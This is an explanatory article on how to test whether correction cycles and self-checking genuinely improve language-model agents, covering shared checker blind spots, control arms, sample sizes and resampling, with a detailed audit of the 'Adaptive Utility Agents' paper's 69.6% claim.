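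The good checker in the earlier repair example approves 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so its approval raises the odds that an answer is right from 4 to 1 (80%) to 18 to 1 (about 95%). A second approval from an equally accurate checker with independent errors would raise the chance to nearly 99%. But if every later check repeats the first verdict, the chance stays at about 95%, and an agent that raises its stated confidence after each of these repeated approvals will become overconfident.

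Brilliant (2026), in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, gives a general version of this argument. Let T be whether the answer is right, G the answer, S the checker's score, and Z the type of problem on which both author and checker tend to fail. If S reveals nothing more about T once G and Z are known, then

I(T; S | G) ≤ I(T; Z | G),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Repeating the check can't get past this limit. The result doesn't prove that self-checking is weak, because Z might reveal a great deal about whether the answer is right. To use the bound, a researcher has to define the shared blind spots in advance, for instance with a fixed list of error types, and Brilliant treats this as an open problem.

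Direct measurements are scarcer than theory. Brilliant cites a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues. On one leaderboard's questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Models shared more errors when they came from the same provider, had the same architecture or were more capable. Some agreement happens by chance, since two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. The 60% figure is also for models answering questions, not checking each other's work.

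Tsui found that 14 models failed, on average, to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own answers, though they could correct identical errors presented as someone else's. A lack of knowledge can't explain that difference. Presenting the answer in a fresh session as another author's work might be enough to get such errors corrected. It wouldn't help with an error that the model misses in anyone's work, such as a time-zone rule it has learned wrongly.

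Errors can also survive when the checker relies on the same evidence as the original answer. Jiang and colleagues had their assistant review answers based on distorted records, without telling it that the answers were wrong. It checked them against the same false records and found no fault in two thirds of them. They conclude that finding a false value repeated consistently throughout memory probably requires an outside signal.

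High approval rates alongside a flat success rate are a sign of this problem, but only if the log has independent outcome labels. A team can measure it by counting how many known wrong answers the checker approves. Including another model's wrong answers to the same questions would show whether the checker approves its own model's mistakes more often. If it does, running the code, consulting the original data or using a checker with different training is more likely to help than another round of review.

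## Testing a claim that correction cycles helped

An agent's results can improve over several correction cycles for reasons unrelated to the corrections. The later tasks may be easier, the agent may get more attempts, or someone may upgrade the model halfway through. To find out whether the corrections helped, a team has to run the same tasks without them.

### Decisions before the first run

The team should first write down its rule for matching repeated errors, its measures, and the one comparison that will decide whether the corrections helped. A trial with several measures, arms and cycles offers dozens of comparisons, and some will favour the corrections by luck. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* reports about 100 differences between agents, so about five of its 95% intervals would exclude zero even if training had no effect. Its main measure, chosen in advance, was the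 ranking of attempts at the same task over the first three steps. No trained agent in the household simulation succeeded on that measure. The improvements on other measures are still evidence, but weaker than success on the main measure would have been.

Statistical software can adjust for the number of comparisons. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, applies the adjustment to every pairwise comparison, not just those someone decides to report. A surprising result outside the plan can become the main question of a second trial. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, registered unexpected findings as new hypotheses and tested them on newly generated programs.

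### Tasks the agent hasn't practised

The agent should receive corrections on one set of tasks and be tested on another. After each cycle, the team freezes the agent's memory and runs the test tasks. Wang and colleagues also kept records of the test runs in a separate log and never fed them back into memory, because each test would otherwise have been practice for the next.

*Who Remembers What?* (2026) shows how much returning tasks can affect a result. The study gave agents several kinds of memory over three rounds of work with different users. In the second round, 149 of 171 attempts were at tasks from the first. A memory kept for one user and one agent raised the pass rate by 12.3 points on tasks that the same pair had met before, but by only 1.6 points on tasks that only unrelated pairs had met. On unseen tasks the pass rate fell by 5.6 points, though that is a difference of only about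 three passes in 52 attempts. The 12.3-point gain matters if a deployed agent will get the same tasks again, but the team should report it separately from the result on unseen tasks.

The test set also needs tasks in which the agent could repeat each recorded mistake, such as writing new functions that convert times to dates. The team should assign tasks to cycles at random, so that no cycle gets an easier set, and give every arm the same tasks in the same order.

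### Four arms

Each arm starts with an identical copy of the agent. The last three arms get the same number of attempts and, as far as possible, the same number of tokens.

| Arm | What the agent gets after a failure | What the arm controls for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | Nothing; it goes on to the next task | Changes in the tasks |
| Retry only | Another attempt from the original prompt | Luck from extra attempts |
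| Uninformative feedback | Another attempt, plus a message of the usual length and form with no information about the failure | The effect of a longer prompt or a request to try again |
| Real feedback | Another attempt, plus the test result or the stored lesson | (the arm under test) |

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, ran a similar trial on 378 short Python tasks. A small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, solved 56.6% of them on the first attempt and 68.8% after up to eight retries with real test results. If the trial had compared only those two arms, the 12.2-point gain would have looked like an effect of the feedback. But the model also reached 68.8% when it saw only its failed program and a notice that it was wrong, and 74.9% when it tried again from the original prompt. Verma found that a model often rewrites nearly the same program when it can see the old one. For the 7B version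 of the model, all four kinds of retry tested gave similar results.

Feedback may work better with stronger models. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) found that repair with error messages matched or beat independent attempts for three of four models, but the two methods also used different temperatures, the setting that controls how much a model's outputs vary. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that revises its own stored skills. On Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks, retrying alone raised success by 26.4 points. When the agent had four attempts with or without skill revision, revision added 2.3 points, a net gain from solving seven tasks that retrying alone did not and failing five that it did.

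Of the comparison conditions, the one with uninformative feedback is the easiest to leave out. Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, studied a model that writes programs for a simulated robot arm. After a failure, software identified the type of failure and gave the model a fixed piece of advice for it, such as to grasp the object before lifting it. With this advice, the model recovered from 85.3% of 252 initial failures within five retries, compared with 68.3% when it retried without advice. However, it recovered from 86.1% both when the advice was for a different type of failure and when it always got the same advice for the task. The advice helped, but there was no sign that it had to match the failure. The 95% interval for the difference (matched minus mismatched advice) runs from −6.3 to +4.8 points, so a small benefit from matching remains possible.

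Mismatched advice still contains information about the task. An uninformative message tests something different, which is whether the content matters at all. İşcan used both real facts about failed tests and generic bullet points in the same layout. The trial covered 290 combinations of task and small model in which eight earlier attempts had all failed:

| What the model saw before trying again | Solved |
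| --- | --- |
| Only the original task | 26 |
| Its failed program | 8 |
| Its failed program and generic bullet points | 11 |
| Its failed program and facts about the failed tests | 26 |

The facts look very helpful compared with the generic bullet points, but compared with a plain retry, they only made up for the harm done by showing the failed program. Both comparisons are correct, but a team deciding whether to build a feedback system needs the comparison with a plain retry.

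An uninformative message used as a placebo must also be unrelated to the failure. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied agents that repeat a tool call after seeing it fail, and used the failure of a different call as the placebo. The two calls shared most of their wording, so the placebo could itself encourage copying. The paper recommends using an unrelated call instead.

If the lessons are general, it is worth adding a fifth arm that puts them in the prompt from the first attempt. Aphale and Singh did this with their fixed advice on 700 new scenes, though they also changed the instruction slightly. First-attempt success rose from 19.3% to 36.9%. Within six attempts, the model solved 92.4% of the scenes, compared with 89.6% when it received advice only after a failure, matched to the type of failure. The 2.8-point difference isn't statistically significant, but a team that sees this result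 may need a better prompt more than correction cycles.

For lessons that build up over many tasks, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes comparing the agent with its accumulated memory to the same agent with its memory reset. A team can do this at the end of any cycle by running each test task both ways.

### What to report in each cycle

For every arm and cycle, the report should give accuracy, Brier score, skill score, AUROC, and the repeat rate with the number of opportunities it is based on. Accuracy is needed because a higher success rate alone can lower the Brier score. If the agent states its confidence several times during a task, the report should score each stage separately, since Lin and colleagues found that pooling can hide overconfidence late in a run.

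The effect of the corrections is then the change in one arm minus the change in the other:

effect = (last cycle − first cycle, with real feedback) − (last cycle − first cycle, in the control arm).

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* compares an agent trained with one version of the Brier reward to a control agent rewarded only for task success and for stating confidence in the correct format. After training, AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.072 in the first agent and by 0.019 in the control, so a gain of 0.053 can be attributed to the Brier reward (95% interval 0.016 to 0.090).

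Measuring each arm's starting score separately adds noise to this calculation. Verma avoided the problem by giving all the retry arms the same first attempts, so their starting scores were identical and cancelled out.

Two checks can show whether the trial would detect a real improvement without reporting a false one. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) compared two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference, and then measured models that had received known amounts of harmful training. For correction cycles, the team can run the no-correction arm twice and compare the two runs, then change a known share of failures to successes in one copy of the log and check that its analysis detects the improvement.

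### How many tasks

The 100-task log from the earlier Brier score example scored 0.318. Its squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.31, so the standard error of the score is 0.31 ÷ √100 = 0.031, and the 95% interval is about 0.318 ± 0.06, or 0.26 to 0.38. If a second agent did 100 different tasks, the difference between the two scores would be uncertain by about 0.09 in each direction.

Running the same tasks in both arms reduces this uncertainty, because a hard task tends to raise the squared error in both. The team subtracts one arm's squared error from the other's on each task. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard error as the standard deviation of those differences divided by √n, where n is the number of tasks.

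To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% level, the team needs roughly

n = 2 × 0.31² × (1 − ρ) × 7.85 ÷ δ²

tasks per arm, where ρ is the correlation between the two arms' squared errors on the same task.

| True difference in Brier score | Different tasks in each arm | Same tasks, ρ = 0.5 | Same tasks, ρ = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 150 | 75 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 600 | 300 | 120 |
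| 0.03 | 1,700 | 840 | 340 |
| 0.02 | 3,800 | 1,900 | 750 |

These numbers are for one comparison between two arms. If the team measures both arms' starting scores separately on other tasks, it needs about twice as many tasks in each cycle.

Measuring the rate of repeated errors also takes many tasks, because only some tasks give the agent a chance to repeat an error. Eight repeats in 40 chances is a rate of 20%, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 35%. Detecting a fall from 20% to 10% takes about 200 chances per arm.

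#### Repeated runs

Part of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and part from the agent's variation between runs. Averaging several runs reduces only the second part, which is often larger. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a test with 164 Python problems on which models score about 50%. If the analysis ignores that two models attempted the same problems, the difference between them has to reach about 11 points to be significant. Comparing them problem by problem lowers the threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many runs of each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

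In a trial of correction cycles, a run is the whole sequence of cycles. A bad lesson stored in the first cycle can affect every later task, so 500 tasks from one run give less evidence than 500 independent tasks would. The team should do several runs, with the practice tasks in a different order each time.

#### Resampling by task

Many studies take several attempts at each task, or several confidence statements from each attempt, and treat them as independent. If three attempts at a task always gave the same result, 40 tasks with three attempts each would provide only as much evidence as 40 single attempts, and a confidence interval that treated all 120 attempts as independent would be too narrow by a factor of 1.7. Kaplan cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

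Resampling whole tasks avoids this error and works for any of the measures. The team draws tasks at random from its log, with replacement, until it has as many as it started with. For each task drawn, it includes all the attempts and confidence statements from every arm. It then recalculates the difference between the arms. The team repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. This interval accounts for the choice of tasks but not for variation between complete sequences, which the team can measure only by running more of them.

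When tasks are scored only as success or failure, the comparison depends only on the tasks where the arms disagree. In Yu and colleagues' result, there were twelve such tasks. The learning arm succeeded on seven and the other arm on five. A fair coin tossed twelve times would give a split at least that uneven 77% of the time.

### An audit of one published claim

Praneeth Tota's *Adaptive Utility Agents* (2026) presents software that records a coding agent's mistakes and feeds corrections back to it. The main reported result is a 69.6% reduction in repeated errors. Tota is the paper's sole author and also built the system. Appendix A gives the data in enough detail to check the result.

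The experiment has two arms, one with correction and one without. Each arm has 500 coding tasks in five cycles of 100, following the same task plan. From the second cycle on, the corrected arm had 14 repeated errors and the uncorrected arm had 46.

#### Where the 69.6% comes from

The simulation uses no language model. *Software Engineering*, another page of the project's documentation, explains that it uses synthetic solutions where a live system would call a model. The program inserts an error into 28% of the tasks, for instance a solution with nested loops and a false claim about how fast it runs. In the corrected arm, once the program has recorded a type of error on a problem, it suppresses that error 78% of the time it comes up again. Tota chose this figure to represent the effect of retraining, which a trial would have to measure.

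The result follows almost directly from the rule. If the same 46 repeats came up in the corrected arm and 22% escaped suppression, about 10 would remain, and anything from 5 to 16 would be unremarkable. The simulation produced 14. If Tota had set the suppression rate to 20%, the reduction would have been about 20%. Like Kaplan's, the simulation is a rehearsal with a known effect. It shows that the counting software works, but provides no evidence that corrections would change a real agent's behaviour.

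The appendix also describes the matching rule in two ways. One version defines a repeat as an error that the system detected in the cycle immediately before, while the other allows any earlier cycle. The uncorrected arm's 46 repeats can't have come from the first version, because that arm has no error detector.

#### Calibration

| Cycle | Brier score, corrected | Brier score, uncorrected | Difference | Repeats, corrected / uncorrected |
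| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.328 | 0.350 | 0.022 | 0 / 0 |
| 2 | 0.218 | 0.252 | 0.034 | 1 / 6 |
| 3 | 0.246 | 0.286 | 0.040 | 4 / 10 |
| 4 | 0.215 | 0.260 | 0.045 | 3 / 15 |
| 5 | 0.106 | 0.150 | 0.044 | 6 / 15 |

The corrected arm's Brier score fell by 0.222 and the uncorrected arm's fell by 0.200, so the corrections account for at most 0.022 of the improvement. Tota writes that the gap between the arms was absent in the first cycle, but half of the final gap had already appeared in that cycle.

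A difference of 0.022 is small for cycles of 100 tasks. The shared task plan should make the comparison more precise than one between two separate samples, but Tota gives no interval for the difference and used only one random seed. Repeating the simulation with hundreds of seeds would take little compute, since it needs neither a model nor a graphics processor.

The program calculates the confidence used in these scores; the agent doesn't state it. After each task, the new value is 80% of the old one plus 20% of the share of tests passed, with a deduction for detected errors. The outcome label also depends on the share of tests passed, so confidence and label aren't independent measurements.

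Tota credits the better Brier score to the deductions for detected errors, but for a false claim about speed, the published formula lowers confidence by at most 2.8 points. The suppression rule is a more likely explanation, because suppressing an error can turn a failed task into a successful one. At the average confidence of about 75%, this lowers the task's squared error from 0.56 to 0.06. The corrected arm had 32 fewer repeats in the last 400 tasks, which would lower its Brier score by 32 × 0.5 ÷ 400 = 0.04, close to the actual average gap of 0.041 over those cycles. The calculation is rough, because the appendix doesn't report accuracy for each cycle and confidence on the affected tasks may differ from the average, but the rule alone could account for the whole gap.

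#### Correlation with correctness

The appendix also reports how strongly correctness correlates with "utility", a score that combines the calculated confidence with two other measures. The correlation was 0.461 with correction and 0.474 without. Tota writes that the pattern reverses by the fifth cycle, but the table shows that the correlation was still lower with correction (0.578) than without (0.589). These differences are too small to favour either arm. The published p-values for the last cycle are also wrong. A correlation of 0.578 over 100 tasks has a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, far above the stated bound of 10⁻⁴⁰.

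#### Eight stubborn errors

In a separate run of ten cycles, Tota identified eight "long-tail" errors, which still had not been suppressed at least three cycles after they were first detected. The appendix attributes them mainly to the same mistake appearing in different forms in the code, which makes it hard to match with the stored correction, and proposes a better matching method.

Chance could produce such errors without any matching problem. Each time a recorded error comes up, it has a 22% chance of escaping. If it comes up three more times in the later cycles, the probability that it escapes at least once, which is enough to put it on the list, is 1 − 0.78³, or 53%. With about 28 inserted errors per cycle and only 25 types of problem, many errors will come up that often, so it is not surprising that eight are on the list. Six of the eight are also of the type that the program inserts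 most often, which has the most chances to escape.

The task-level records would allow a direct test of the matching explanation. If the listed types of error escaped about 22% of the time, counting every occurrence of each type across all the problems, the explanation would be unnecessary. It would gain support if some types escaped much more often than others.

#### The one real retraining cycle

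The project also includes an experiment with real models, using two specialised versions of Qwen2.5-7B and a smaller model that settles disagreements between them. The system collected 502 pairs of preferred and rejected answers and used such pairs to retrain a model. An automatic gate compared the new version with the old one and blocked the new one from being deployed. On a set of adversarial questions, the share of answers with detected contradictions had risen from 45% to 60%. The utility score had barely changed on one test and fallen on the other. Tota concludes that the model had learned the training examples too narrowly.

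The appendix doesn't give the number of questions. All the published percentages are multiples of five, which would fit a test of only 20 questions, so the rise in contradictions might be just three answers. Even so, this is the project's only evidence about what retraining on corrections does to a real model, and the result is opposite in direction to the simulation's.

Tota deserves credit for publishing the suppression rate, the results of both arms and the failed retraining, but the project's summaries are less carefully written. Its package page, *Adaptive Utility Agents*, lists the 69.6% as "Measured (this work)", and the project's landing page lists it among the results of the experiment on real hardware.

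### A checklist

1. Did a real agent do the tasks, or did the author program the improvement in?
2. Did the author choose the matching rule, the measures and the main comparison before seeing the results?
3. Did the agent take its tests on tasks it had not practised, with its memory frozen?
4. Did a retry-only arm and an arm with uninformative feedback get as many attempts as the corrected arm?
5. Do the outcome labels come from a check that is independent of both the agent and its confidence?
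6. Does the report give accuracy, Brier score, skill score, AUROC and repeat rate for every cycle and arm, with the number of chances to repeat?
7. Is the claimed effect the difference between the arms' changes, rather than the change in the corrected arm?
8. Does the interval around that difference come from resampling whole tasks, and did the author run the full sequence of cycles more than once?
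9. Do the tables support what the text and the headline claim?
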